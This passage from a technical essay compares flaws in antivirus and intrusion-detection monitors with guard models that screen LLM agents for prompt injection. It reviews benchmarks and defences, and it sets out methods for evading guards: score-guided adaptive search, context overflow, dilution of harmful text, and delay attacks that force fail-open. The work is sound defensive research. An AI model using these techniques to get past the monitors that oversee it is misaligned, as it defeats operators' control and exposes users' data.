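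Ormandy (2016) found similar flaws at Symantec, which used one core engine across its Symantec and Norton brands. Fortune (2016) counted 17 affected business products and eight for consumers and small firms. On Windows, some of the code that unpacked compressed programs ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Because an attack needed no action from the user, it could have spread by itself between machines. Symantec also used code from open-source libraries that it had not updated for at least seven years, and dozens of vulnerabilities in that code had become public in that time.

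Symantec released an advisory on the day Ormandy published, as eWeek reported, and issued fixes. Ullrich (2016), in *Critical Symantec Endpoint Protection Vulnerability*, warned users that the automatic virus signature updates did not install these fixes and that they had to update the product itself.

Ormandy and Koret both recommended a sandbox, a restricted process that cannot do much damage if an attacker takes it over. Koret pointed out that an engine needs high privileges only to fetch a file, and can then pass the contents to a process with few privileges to inspect. He knew of only three antivirus products that sandboxed or emulated their dangerous code.

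### Flaws found and infections prevented

These studies counted flaws in antivirus products, not the infections the products prevented, so they cannot prove that users would have been safer without the software. That would require comparing infections of every kind on similar computers with and without it. Ormandy explicitly did not address how well antivirus software works, and Koret wrote that he was not telling people to do without it. Krebs on Security (2014) called antivirus software a "somewhat antiquated and ineffective" approach but still a useful layer, partly because it often recognises new malware that resembles older malware.

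The answer probably also depends on the attacker. Ormandy argued that protection against opportunistic malware, which infects any machine it can, should not increase exposure to targeted attacks. A home user and an embassy could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same list of flaws. Ormandy cited a price list for antivirus exploits, published by WikiLeaks, as evidence that attackers wanted such flaws. The list suggests that there were buyers, but it doesn't show how often they used the exploits.

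At least one well-documented attack depended on security products. On 19 March 2004 the Witty worm, a program that spreads by itself, began infecting computers through a flaw in monitors and firewalls made by Internet Security Systems (Shannon and Moore, 2004, *The Spread of the Witty Worm*). It deleted randomly chosen sections of the hard drive until the machine stopped working, according to the internet measurement group CAIDA (2004). The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2004) reports that Witty infected about 12,000 machines and that the firm that discovered the flaw had announced it only the day before the attack, so users had very little time to install a fix. These computers would have been immune to Witty without the vulnerable products, but whether they would have been safer overall depends on what the products had already stopped.

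### Monitors that read traffic differently

RealSecure, one of the products Witty exploited, had already done badly in a test for a different reason. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) examined network intrusion detection systems, which watch copies of the packets (small units of data) that machines exchange. Such a monitor has to predict how the receiving machine will handle the packets, and can be wrong. Operating systems follow different rules for damaged or conflicting packets, and a machine short of memory may discard packets that the monitor treats as accepted. The monitor may then include data that the target discarded or leave out data that the target kept, so it searches for an attack in a different message from the one the target received.

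Ptacek and Newsham sent a known attack on web servers across a small network in 27 patterns, including two plain versions to confirm that each monitor was working. The target machine printed what it received, so they could compare that with the monitor's report. All four products recognised the plain versions, but a skilled attacker could completely evade each product. They cautioned against ranking the products by failed tests, because a single bug could cause a group of failures. They could run only some of the tests on one product, and another was a toolkit for building monitors. Some flaws were easy to fix, but several had no obvious solution unless the monitor got a second source of information about which packets the target had accepted.

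A monitor is also easier to overload than the machines it protects, because each machine handles only its own traffic while the monitor must follow all of it. An attacker can make the monitor miss packets by exhausting its memory or processing time. These monitors only watched copies of the traffic, so they failed open, meaning that the traffic continued without inspection. Koret found a similar weakness in antivirus software 16 years later. Files that took very long to unpack could keep some scanners busy, and most products let the user open other files in the meantime.

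Some monitors reacted to an apparent attack by blocking its source address. A sender can forge that address, so an attacker could make a monitor block servers that its own network needed. Ptacek and Newsham concluded that automatic reactions might do more harm than good, and advised operators never to use them against attacks that are easy to forge.

### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024 CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, crashed computers it was protecting, with no attacker involved. Falcon runs a program called a sensor on each of a customer's computers. To respond quickly to new attacks, CrowdStrike sends detection rules to the sensors separately from new versions of the sensor itself. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one such update caused the crashes.

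In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a type of rule for detecting misuse of the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The definition of the rule type listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as every rule accepted any value for the 21st input, because the sensor then did not read it. On 19 July a new rule required a particular value for that input. When the sensor tried to check it, it read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

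Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, where such an error crashes the whole machine. That part also loads early during startup, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate of about 8.5 million affected devices. That was under 1% of Windows devices, but the outage disrupted hospitals and airlines. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

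CrowdStrike had several checks that could have caught the mismatch. It tested the sensor before release, stress-tested the new type of rule and had already sent out several rules of that type without trouble. But the tests and the earlier rules all accepted any value for the 21st input. An automatic validator then approved the faulty rule because it relied on the definition, which specified 21 inputs. Several checks missed the same mistake because they shared an assumption, a correlated failure much like the ones Knight and Leveson observed.

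The faulty component was an ordinary pattern-matching rule, separate from Falcon's machine-learning models, so deterministic checks can also be unsafe to depend on. CrowdStrike later added a check on the length of the list and tests for every input. It also began sending new rules to a small group of machines first, and gave customers more control over when updates arrive. About 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July. SC Media UK quotes Hans de Vries, chief operating officer of the European Union's cybersecurity agency, as calling the outage "an interesting lesson for the bad guys" because a single mechanism had started it.

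### How far the comparison with guard models goes

Guard models, like antivirus engines, are automatically exposed to hostile input. If two vendors have built their guards on the same underlying model, the furniture shop may buy both and repeat the mistake of buying the same engine twice.

Like a network monitor, a guard can misread what it inspects. For example, it might receive only the beginning of a long review while the assistant receives all of it. A mismatch is harder to detect when both receive the same text but interpret it differently. Ptacek and Newsham could print what the target machine had received, but there is no equivalent record of how a language model interpreted a review. The closest available evidence is the assistant's proposed action, such as sending an email, which a guard can check before the assistant carries it out.

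A guard that must approve each tool result is more like Falcon than like a passive monitor, because the assistant cannot continue without it. A faulty guard update could flag every review and stop the assistants of all the vendor's clients on the same morning, though it would probably not crash the shop's computers. Trying each update on a small share of traffic first would limit the damage.

Automatic reactions need similar care. If the shop suspends accounts after blocking a review, an attacker may try to get honest customers suspended, perhaps by persuading them to paste in text that the guard will flag. This is harder than forging a packet's source address, because reviewers have to sign in.

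The comparison fails for the most serious antivirus flaws, which let a file run code with the engine's privileges. A classifier guard with no tools or credentials returns a label, and an attacker who controls that label can only get a hostile review approved or a harmless one blocked. Such a guard has roughly the design Ormandy and Koret wanted for antivirus engines, with inspection kept separate from privileges. The ordinary software around the guard, such as code that unpacks attachments, can still have the same kinds of flaws as an antivirus parser.

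A guard is harder to repair, however. Kaspersky could fix a parsing mistake and check that the same file no longer triggered it. A guard's vendor can retrain it on a review it missed, but has no comparable way to confirm that it will catch the same instruction in different words.

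## Guard models under fixed and adaptive attacks

After retraining a guard on a review it missed, a vendor can only test the guard on other attacks and count the failures. Some researchers test guards on a fixed set of attacks that they don't adjust to the guard. Others use adaptive attacks, revising each text until it gets past the guard or the budget runs out. Several guards that stop nearly all fixed attacks let most adaptive ones through.

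### How AgentDojo keeps score

Many of these tests use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. It gives an agent simulated accounts at a bank, a travel service, an office suite and the messaging service Slack. Each scenario pairs a task from the user, such as scheduling a meeting, with a task from the attacker, such as sending private data to a stranger. The attacker's text is in material the agent may read during the user's task, such as an email.

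When the agent stops, a program compares the final state of the accounts with the state each task should have produced. For example, if the attacker wanted a payment made, the program checks for that payment. The user's task and the attacker's task are scored separately, so an agent can complete both, one or neither. Both scores are needed because a guard that blocked every tool call would stop every attack but also keep the agent from doing the user's work.

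### Two defences that did well

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary language models, with no special training, as guards on tool results. The program sends each tool result to the guard, which checks for an injected instruction and copies out any it finds. The program then finds those words in the original, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, deletes them and passes the rest to the agent. In the furniture shop example, the assistant would still receive the hostile review's remarks about the wood.

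The evaluation covered 629 scenarios with four well-known attack styles, and counted an attacker's goal as reached if any of the four succeeded. Against an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with no defence, the attack success rate was 54.5%. With GPT-4.1 also acting as the guard, it was zero. The guard missed 0.13% of the contaminated tool results and flagged 0.56% of the clean ones. The agent completed the user's task and avoided the attacker's in 72.0% of runs, up from 64.3% without the guard, because it could carry on once the program had deleted the injected text.

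When used as a guard, the model recognised nearly all the injected instructions, though it often obeyed them as an agent. A guard's task was to look for instructions, while an agent encounters them in the middle of another task. But the four styles of attack were aimed at agents, so they did not test Willison's objection that an attacker can also write instructions to the guard.

The guard also had to be a fairly capable model. GPT-3.5, an older model without knowledge of prompt injection, missed 60% of the contaminated results until Shi and colleagues added a definition to its instructions. They also tested three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 63% of clean results. When it reasoned before answering, it instead missed 76% of the attacks. Reasoning reduced the share of attacks missed by the 8-billion-parameter version from 27% to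 16%. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors of either kind, with or without reasoning.

Even with a low false-positive rate of 0.56% per tool result, a harmless task with 20 tool calls would have about an 11% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. A false alarm often does little damage because PromptArmor deletes a passage instead of stopping the task. In a later test by other researchers, agents with PromptArmor completed three fewer of 92 user tasks than undefended agents when there was no attack.

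That later test comes from *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposed a defence that inspects the agent's actions. The defence checks whether the agent would still take an action if it could not follow instructions in the outside text. A guard that reads tool results, by contrast, has to recognise an instruction however the attacker phrases it.

When the agent proposes a tool call, a model rewrites the outside text to remove commands but keep the facts. For example, an instruction in a review to look up customer records would become a statement that the review mentions looking them up. The agent then repeats the same step with the rewritten text and an otherwise unchanged history. If it proposes the same call again, the call goes ahead. If it no longer uses that tool, the program blocks the original call and warns the agent of a possible injection. If it uses the tool with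 different details, such as another recipient, a separate model judges whether the original call fits the user's request.

AttriGuard stopped every attack in the main comparison, which used 882 AgentDojo scenarios, four styles of attack and two agent models. With no attack, an agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 62 of 92 tasks with AttriGuard and 53 without it. An agent running Meta's Llama 3.3 completed 50 with it and 55 without. AttriGuard nearly tripled the average running time, from 11 to 32 seconds on Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds on Llama.

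As He and colleagues acknowledge, the method does not cover attacks that only change what the agent writes, such as making it give a false delivery date. It also excludes tasks in which the user lets untrusted text decide what the agent does, such as a request to do everything on a list that an attacker can edit. The outside text is supposed to determine the action in these tasks, so testing whether it did cannot distinguish an attack from legitimate instructions.

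### The cost in false positives

PromptArmor must call a large model for every tool result. Many open guards are small classifiers that run much faster, but some have far higher false-positive rates. Mozilla.ai tested ten of them in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, using 11,250 emails and 22,550 tables that contained injections, and 11,248 harmless prompts from another collection.

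The results include each guard's recall (the share of attacks it caught) and precision (the share of its alarms that were real attacks). The false-positive rates in the last column below are calculated from these figures and the sizes of the collections.

| Guard | Attacks caught in emails | Attacks caught in tables | Harmless prompts flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset | 100% | 100% | about 56% |
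| PIGuard | 96% | 94% | about 26% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 58% | 4% | about 25% |
| Sentinel | 82% | 2% | about 6% |
| Harm Guard | 46% | 9% | about 1% |

Two other guards caught every attack at about the same precision as Deepset. Sentinel looked like the best compromise on emails but was nearly useless on tables, so a result on one kind of text is a poor guide to results on another. PIGuard did well on both and was singled out for praise in the test's report. But at least half of the test items were attacks. If the furniture shop receives 10 injections in 10,000 tasks and the false-positive rate carries over, PIGuard would catch nine or ten of them and raise about 2,600 false alarms. The shop's false-positive rate could be different, because the harmless test items were prompts written for a chatbot, not product reviews.

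He and colleagues measured the effect on agents directly. When not under attack, the Gemini agent completed 53 of 92 tasks without a guard model, 32 with PIGuard, and 37 with PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta. But PromptGuard stopped fewer attacks than PIGuard, reducing their average success rate only from 17% to 10%.

Mozilla.ai also tested two reasoning guards on a different task, judging whether an agent had called the right tool with the right details. When one of them, FlowJudge, judged the same calls three times, its verdicts agreed only weakly between runs (about 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of its written explanations also contradicted its scores. Neither guard was trained for this task, and the calls were faulty rather than hostile, so the results don't measure how well such guards detect attacks. But the contradictions show that a guard's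 written explanation may not reliably describe how it reached its verdict.

### Results from the newest models

The agents in these experiments ran on models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models resist injection much better without any guard, according to developers' safety reports, called system cards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives figures for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. When the model worked in a web browser without extra safeguards, 3.7% of attacks succeeded. Auto Mode adds a guard that scans incoming text for instructions and another that reviews risky actions before they run. With it turned on, no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios.

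The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports a second test, by the security firm Gray Swan, which used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The attack success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. The rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0% with 15 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card.

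Which model resists prompt injection better depends on the test. Without safeguards, the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in the browser, with an attack success rate of 0.93%, but worse in the Gray Swan test, with a rate of 5.9% after 15 attempts.

Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of future attacks, zero successes would also be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers don't choose their attacks at random, so that limit may not hold in practice, and the result comes from one developer's test of its own product.

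As models get better at resisting attacks, a guard has fewer to prevent. In the earlier break-even example, the guard cut attack success from 50% to 5% and was worth adding if a compromise did more harm than 22 blocked tasks. If the assistant alone falls for only 3.7% of attacks and the guard stops them all, the threshold rises to about 270 blocked tasks at the same 1% false-positive rate. For a shop with a better model, a guard therefore needs to produce fewer false positives or prevent a more serious harm to be worth adding.

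### Attacks that adapt to the guard

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations reported attacks on 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the defences had been published with claims of near-zero attack success rates, but the researchers got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. The defences included guard models, special prompts, extra training and hidden test signals. Some were meant to stop users from extracting harmful answers, and others to stop prompt injection.

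Four of the 12 defences were guard models. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. Model Armor is a commercial Google product whose design is not public. Nasr and colleagues attacked all four with an automated search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. A language model wrote candidate texts, the search program tested each one on the guarded agent, and another model rated the outcome from 1 to 10. The best candidates became the starting point for new ones. The attacking model also received the guard's verdict and confidence score. Each scenario allowed up to 800 attempts, though most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200.

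The results for an agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro were as follows. The last column covers only scenarios in which the search succeeded.

| Guard | User tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
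| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard resisted the adaptive attacks best. It lowered attack success by 30 percentage points in the fixed test and by 29 in the adaptive one, but it also nearly halved the number of tasks the agent completed. At the shop's rate of 10 injections in 10,000 tasks, it would prevent about three compromises and spoil about 3,500 tasks, so it would be worth using only if one compromise did more harm than roughly 1,200 spoiled tasks. An operator would presumably make the guard less strict rather than accept that many spoiled tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep even their small advantage after such an adjustment.

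An agent on GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. The search succeeded 75% of the time with no guard, 49% with PIGuard and 56% with Model Armor. PromptGuard made no difference, and the rate was slightly higher with Protect AI's detector, at 81%. Results varied considerably between searches, so the rise may be due to chance.

People did even better than the automated search. More than 500 entrants competed for $20,000 in prizes, writing injections by hand and watching the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the entrants because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once.

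Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously hostile. A guard strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of ordinary text, as in the shop example, where reviews are full of harmless commands. Using several guards together did not stop the attacks either, which is to be expected if guards tend to miss the same texts. Nasr and colleagues still call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers.

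He and colleagues adapted this search to test PromptArmor and AttriGuard. They gave the attacker 200 attempts in each of 61 scenarios, along with a description of each defence and a summary of its decisions during the run. PromptArmor had stopped every fixed attack in those scenarios. The adaptive search got past it in 18 scenarios (29.5%) with the Gemini agent and 25 (41.0%) with the Llama agent. It got past AttriGuard in four (6.6%) and six (9.8%), respectively. When the limit with the Gemini agent rose to 500 attempts, the search got past PromptArmor in one more scenario and AttriGuard in no more.

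In all of AttriGuard's failures, the attacker wanted the agent to visit a particular website, which could pass for a sensible way to help with the user's request. The outside text therefore only had to make a suggestion, and removing its commands changed nothing. Sending other customers' records to a stranger is harder to pass off as help with a question about an oak table, so the result may be more encouraging for the shop than the average suggests. However, He et al. used a stricter setting in this test than in the main comparison, and on another model that setting lowered the share of user tasks completed from 70.6% to 67.6%.

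Shi et al. had run their own adaptive test of PromptArmor and found an attack success rate of only 0.34%. Their search produced general attack templates, and they applied the best five to every scenario, whereas He et al. ran a new search for each scenario. The two teams also used different models for their agents, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to show that calling a test "adaptive" means little unless the method and budget are also given.

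### How much real attackers know

The attackers in these tests had unusually good information. They knew what the user would ask, saw what the agent did and received the guard's score after each attempt. He et al. call such an all-knowing attacker unlikely in practice. Nasr et al. grant this access deliberately, following a convention in security research that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works.

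Access to the guard is the easiest part for an attacker to obtain. Anyone can download PromptGuard, PIGuard or Protect AI's detector and read its scores without alerting the shop. A guard that runs only on a vendor's servers and returns a verdict without a score reveals less. The attacker still has to find out which guard the shop uses.

The shop's assistant is harder to observe. An attacker who posts a hostile review does not know what the next customer will ask. The attacker can sign in as a customer and ask about the oak table, but sees only the reply and any email that arrives, not the assistant's tool calls. Each attempt also requires posting another review, unless the attacker has built a copy of the system to practise on. If the shop suspends accounts after the first blocked review, an attack that needs 46 attempts becomes difficult to carry out.

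Limited knowledge of a defence slows attackers down but does not necessarily stop them. One of the 12 defences, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls, since these must have come from the outside text. When a search for attacks had no description of MELON, it still succeeded 76% of the time against a Llama agent, and a full description raised the rate to 95%. The entrants in the human contest did not know whether a defence was present, but they could see the agent's every step, and the prize of several thousand dollars may exceed what a thief would gain from the shop's records.

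### Two further weaknesses and one repair

Two studies found weaknesses in how guards read text. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks can get past guards that inspect as few as 512 tokens at a time, while the models behind them can read as many as 400,000. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) found an attack for each of five open guards. Each attack made the guard mark as safe at least 93% of the harmful items it had previously flagged.

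The five guards screen for harmful requests in general, not prompt injection specifically. Kanwat also counted an attack as successful if it got past the guard, without checking whether a model behind the guard would follow it. An attack on a guarded agent has to get past the guard and also make the model follow it.

Kanwat then tried to repair one of the five, a guard called Shieldstral. The attack works because text the attacker adds can lower the score of a harmful request that is still there in full. The repair trains the guard to give a text at least the score of its most harmful part. If f₀ is the score that the original guard gives, *c* the whole text and *s* any of its parts, the training target is

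target(*c*) = max( f₀(*c*), max f₀(*s*) )

The first term keeps the score high when a text is harmful only as a whole, and the second stops harmless additions from diluting a harmful passage.

The success rate of newly worded attacks, of types that Kanwat had kept out of the training, fell from 75% to 0.8% in one training run and 1.6% in another. A version trained to match only the original item's score, rather than the maximum, resisted the attack almost as well, but it learned to ignore the added text. When harmless items carried a harmful addition, that version flagged 0.8% of them, while the version trained on the maximum flagged all of them.

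The training barely changed the guard's performance on ordinary text. The guard caught 47% of harmful items before the training and 46% to 47% afterwards, with slightly fewer false positives. It therefore missed more than half of the harmful items even without an attack. The 75% and 0.8–1.6% figures cover only items that the guard initially caught.

Kanwat then gave an attacker the repaired guard's score after each attempt. With up to 300 attempts per item, the attacker got 47 of 50 items past the guard. The successful text usually varied a feature of the attack that the training examples had barely covered. In 26 of the 47 cases, a similar search succeeded by adding only harmless text, so part of the weakness was unrelated to the attack that the repair was designed to stop. Putting special markers that an attacker's text cannot reproduce around the untrusted text reduced the number of items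 that got past the guard from 47 to 34.

### Why the tests disagree

A fixed test measures the average success rate of a set collection of attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker searches for a text that works, however rare such texts are. If one text in a thousand gets through, the average success rate is 0.1%, which looks excellent, but an attacker who tries 800 texts at random has a 55% chance of finding one that works.

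Attacks drawn at random from the test collection succeeded against Kanwat's repaired guard about 1% of the time. A search that tried 654 variants and 30 random changes without using the guard's scores beat it on four of 50 items. A search guided by the scores beat it on 47, with fewer than half as many attempts. However, the guided search could also draw on a pool of ordinary user prompts, and every one of its successful texts used one, so guidance was not the only difference between the two searches.

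A fixed test can still expose a bad guard, such as Sentinel, which missed most attacks in tables. Fixed collections are also the practical way to count false positives and to compare a guard before and after an update. They roughly represent attackers who reuse published texts without checking the results, and who are probably common. However, well-known attacks may be in the training data of newer models, and He et al. suspect that this explains some of the good results, including PromptArmor's. Shi et al. had tested whether GPT-4.1 could complete AgentDojo's texts from memory, and it came close for only 3.5% of them. The model therefore probably had not memorised the benchmark, but it may still have learned the general style of the attacks.

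An adaptive test that breaks a guard shows that someone with the same access and number of attempts can get past it. It doesn't predict how many attacks on the shop will succeed, since most attackers will not make 800 attempts. A failed attack proves less, because a better search might succeed. AttriGuard's results at 500 attempts are good evidence that it resists the attack method tested, but weaker evidence that it would resist an inventive person.

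Repeated attempts within a conversation can also raise an attack's success rate. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports Cisco's tests of 15 models without guards, in which attackers typed to the model directly. For GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 2.7% with a single message to 24.7% over a longer conversation, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it rose from 3.6% to 16.2%. The rate fell for three Amazon models, including Nova Micro, where it dropped from 64.9% to 30.9%. Single-message tests can therefore understate the risk and rank models in the wrong order.

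The shop can treat the fixed-attack result as a reasonable guide to its risk from casual attackers, and the adaptive-attack result as a warning about anyone with a reason to target it. How much weight each result deserves depends on what the assistant can access.

### When a guard replaces another control

If an attacker evades a guard that can only block, the assistant is about as exposed as it would be without one, except that attackers can also deliberately cause delays and false alarms. An easily evaded guard therefore makes the shop less safe only if the shop relaxes another control because of it, much as *Challenger*'s managers relied on the second seal.

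In at least one clear case, a guard has replaced another control. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask the user before running a command. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Auto Mode, which replaces those questions with automatic checks, has been the default since mid-August 2026. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then made a small number of targeted attempts, and roughly 60% to 80% succeeded.

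This shows that a developer will substitute a guard for human approval, but not that users became less safe, because neither test measured how many of the same attacks a person would have approved. Suppose a user tired of approval requests accepts 20% of malicious commands. A guard that misses 1% of them is much safer than that user, and one that misses 70% is much less safe. With these figures, the same change could protect most users from ordinary attacks but expose a few to an attacker who has studied the product.

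Keeping both checks would avoid the choice but interrupt the user more often. If the guard and the user failed independently, even targeted attacks would get past both only 14% of the time (70% of 20%). He et al. suggest a compromise for AttriGuard, in which the user confirms only the actions that the guard has flagged. This reduces the harm from false positives, since the user can approve legitimate actions, but it doesn't help with attacks that the guard misses, because the user never sees them.

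We still don't know how often operators loosen permissions after installing a guard. To find out, a study would have to compare the permissions that similar teams grant their agents with and without a guard, and none of these did. Permission rules also differ from approval by a tired person, because no wording in a review can override them. If the shop lifted its limit on email recipients because a guard scored 0% in a fixed test, it would replace a limit that always holds with a guard whose score is only an average over the attacks in that test.

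## Attacks that exist only because a guard model is there

Some attacks use the guard model itself to do harm, and switching the guard off would end that harm. An attacker can plant text that keeps the guard busy for so long that the assistant stops working, or text that makes the guard block legitimate requests. Planted text can also end up in the data that the guard's vendor uses to retrain it.

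### Delay

The assistant has to wait for the guard's verdict, and a reasoning guard takes longer the more it writes before giving one. How much it writes depends partly on the text it is inspecting, which an attacker may have written. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for texts that make the analysis as long as possible. Such an attack can succeed even if the verdict is correct, because a guard that takes ten minutes to block a bad action still delays the assistant by ten minutes.

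The attacker in this study can put text where an agent may read it, such as on a web page, but cannot see the target guard's instructions or internal workings. Zhou and colleagues therefore developed the attack texts on one open guard, TS-Guard-8B, whose full analysis they could read, and then tried them on guards built on other models. The guards judged situations from the benchmarks AgentDojo, ASB (varied safety risks) and AgentHarm (openly harmful tasks). For comparison, each guard also analysed harmless text of the same length.

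The planted texts made the analyses 13 to 63 times as long, while six earlier methods of slowing down language models made them only 1.1 to 1.2 times as long. That comparison used a single model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and two of the earlier methods were partial reconstructions because their code was not public. Many of the earlier methods give the model an unrelated problem to solve, which a guard tends to treat as one more thing to inspect. The new texts prolong the safety analysis itself, so the thoroughness of a guard's analysis makes it vulnerable to them.

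According to the paper's abstract, the texts transferred to eight models, but the eight in the results include TS-Guard-8B, which was used to develop the texts. The three closed models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash) are small or old, so a guard built on a current large model might behave differently. The multiples also depend on how much a guard normally writes. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini wrote 14,000 characters under attack, about 20 times its usual amount. Qwen3.5-9B wrote about 21,000 characters without an attack.

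Zhou and colleagues then measured delays in four agent systems. One used LangGraph, a framework in which several agents pass work to one another, with a guard that checked what they passed on. Over 25 tasks, the delay depended on where the planted text entered:

| Where the text entered | Mean time per check, compared with normal | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a tool | 10.3 times | 106.0 times |
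| Message between agents | 8.0 times | 148.2 times |
| Shared memory | 3.3 times | 27.8 times |
| User's instruction | 1.6 times | 3.4 times |

The longest check took just over 12 minutes instead of about five seconds. Such long checks were rare, so the averages were far lower. On average, the guard wrote 12.3 times as much as usual on healthcare tasks and 1.3 times as much on legal ones.

In one arrangement, four agents shared a guard that handled one check at a time. After one agent read the planted text, the others waited between 113 and 146 seconds for their checks, and the system's throughput fell by 23.3%. If a vendor runs one guard for many shops, a planted review in one shop could delay customers of another.

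The coding agent OpenHands uses its own model, rather than a separate guard, to rate the risk of each action, as in the risk-rating scheme described earlier. Text planted in a project's introductory file made the model write 25.9 times as much on average, and the file stays in the project to affect later sessions. However, the results table counts only three tasks for each type of file, although the study describes 20. The reported time spent on security checks in a single task rose from about 138 seconds to over 59 minutes, but this appears to be an extrapolation, since 138 seconds multiplied by 25.9 is just under an hour. The same model also plans the work, so some of the delay might remain without the risk rating.

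### Why a time limit only moves the problem

The obvious remedy is to stop waiting after a set time. The program then has no verdict, so it must either fail open or fail closed. Zhou and colleagues tested both with a web agent that carried out ten shopping tasks on a site they had built, while a guard checked each step.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Mean checking time per step | Tokens written by the guard per task |
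|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.3 seconds | 793 |
| Attack, no time limit | 4 of 10 | 35.3 seconds | 31,203 |
| Attack, 30-second limit, fail open | 6 of 10 | 22.3 seconds | 2,409 |
| Attack, 30-second limit, fail closed | 3 of 10 | 57.5 seconds | 5,644 |

The limit greatly reduced how much the guard wrote, so it would protect a shop from a very large bill, but it did not make the guard work as intended. When the program failed open, the agent went through the checkout in 11 steps, 10 of them without a verdict, and submitted the payment details. When the program failed closed, it blocked 34 of 55 actions.

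With only ten tasks, a difference of one or two completed tasks could be chance, so the counts of unchecked and blocked actions are better evidence. The 57.5 seconds per step is odd because it exceeds the 30-second limit. Perhaps the agent retried blocked steps, which Kellogg warned programs might do.

If a guard fails open, an attacker who can delay it may also be able to get malicious content past it and steal data. In their discussion of defences, Zhou and colleagues say that the LangGraph guard reached its output limit and passed malicious content it would normally have blocked. Elsewhere they call such a bypass only a plausible consequence, so it is unclear how strong their evidence is.

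Suppose the furniture shop's guard misses 10% of hostile reviews and times out on 0.5% of checks for ordinary technical reasons. If the program fails open, 10.45% of hostile reviews get through, by the earlier formula m + (1 − m)q. If an attacker can raise the timeout rate *q* to 80% for hostile reviews, 82% get through and the guard loses most of its value, even though it still misses only 10% of the hostile reviews it finishes checking.

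If the program fails closed, the loss depends on how much the guard checks in each call. When all the reviews of the oak table go to the guard in one call and that call times out, the program withholds all of them and leaves the customer's question about assembly unanswered. If the guard checks each review in a separate call, the program can leave out the one that timed out and answer from the rest. The customer loses very little, so failing closed is reasonable in that case.

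The email with her delivery date is different because the program has nothing to send in its place. But a guard that reads only the email, its recipient and the customer's request never receives the review, so the attacker's text can reach it only through what the assistant writes. Zhou and colleagues found that when agents rewrote a text, they often removed the parts that caused delay, but texts developed to survive rewriting still worked.

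Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker succeeds whether the program fails open or closed. That is true when an action is both necessary and dangerous, such as a payment. But the shop can fail closed on a single review and lose little. It can also fail open with less risk if deterministic controls restrict the database and the email tool, because those controls still apply when the guard is absent.

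A check that times out still uses the guard's capacity. If the guard can run four checks at once and a normal check takes five seconds, it can handle 48 a minute. A check that runs to a 30-second limit takes the place of six normal ones. If the assistant reads the delaying review eight times a minute, those checks occupy all four places, and every other check in the shop has to wait. The attacker can sign in and ask about the same table eight times a minute, though that many questions would be unusual.

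### Short answers, separate queues and stored verdicts

A guard that cannot write at length is the most direct protection against delay. A classifier guard's running time depends on the length of its input, which the program can limit, and not on how much analysis the input provokes. The study's fourth system, an agent that operated a desktop computer, supports this. Its guard, ShieldAgent, ran three checks on each action and was trained to give short answers. Planted text alone did not make it write long analyses. Zhou and colleagues got a 14-fold delay only by forcing the model to keep writing past the point where it would normally stop, which someone who can only post a review cannot do.

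A short answer may be less accurate, although how much less seems to depend on the model. In the PromptArmor tests, reasoning helped the middle-sized Qwen3 guard but made almost no difference to the largest. A large model that answers in a word or two might therefore lose little accuracy, at least against fixed attacks, but a larger model costs more to run on every check.

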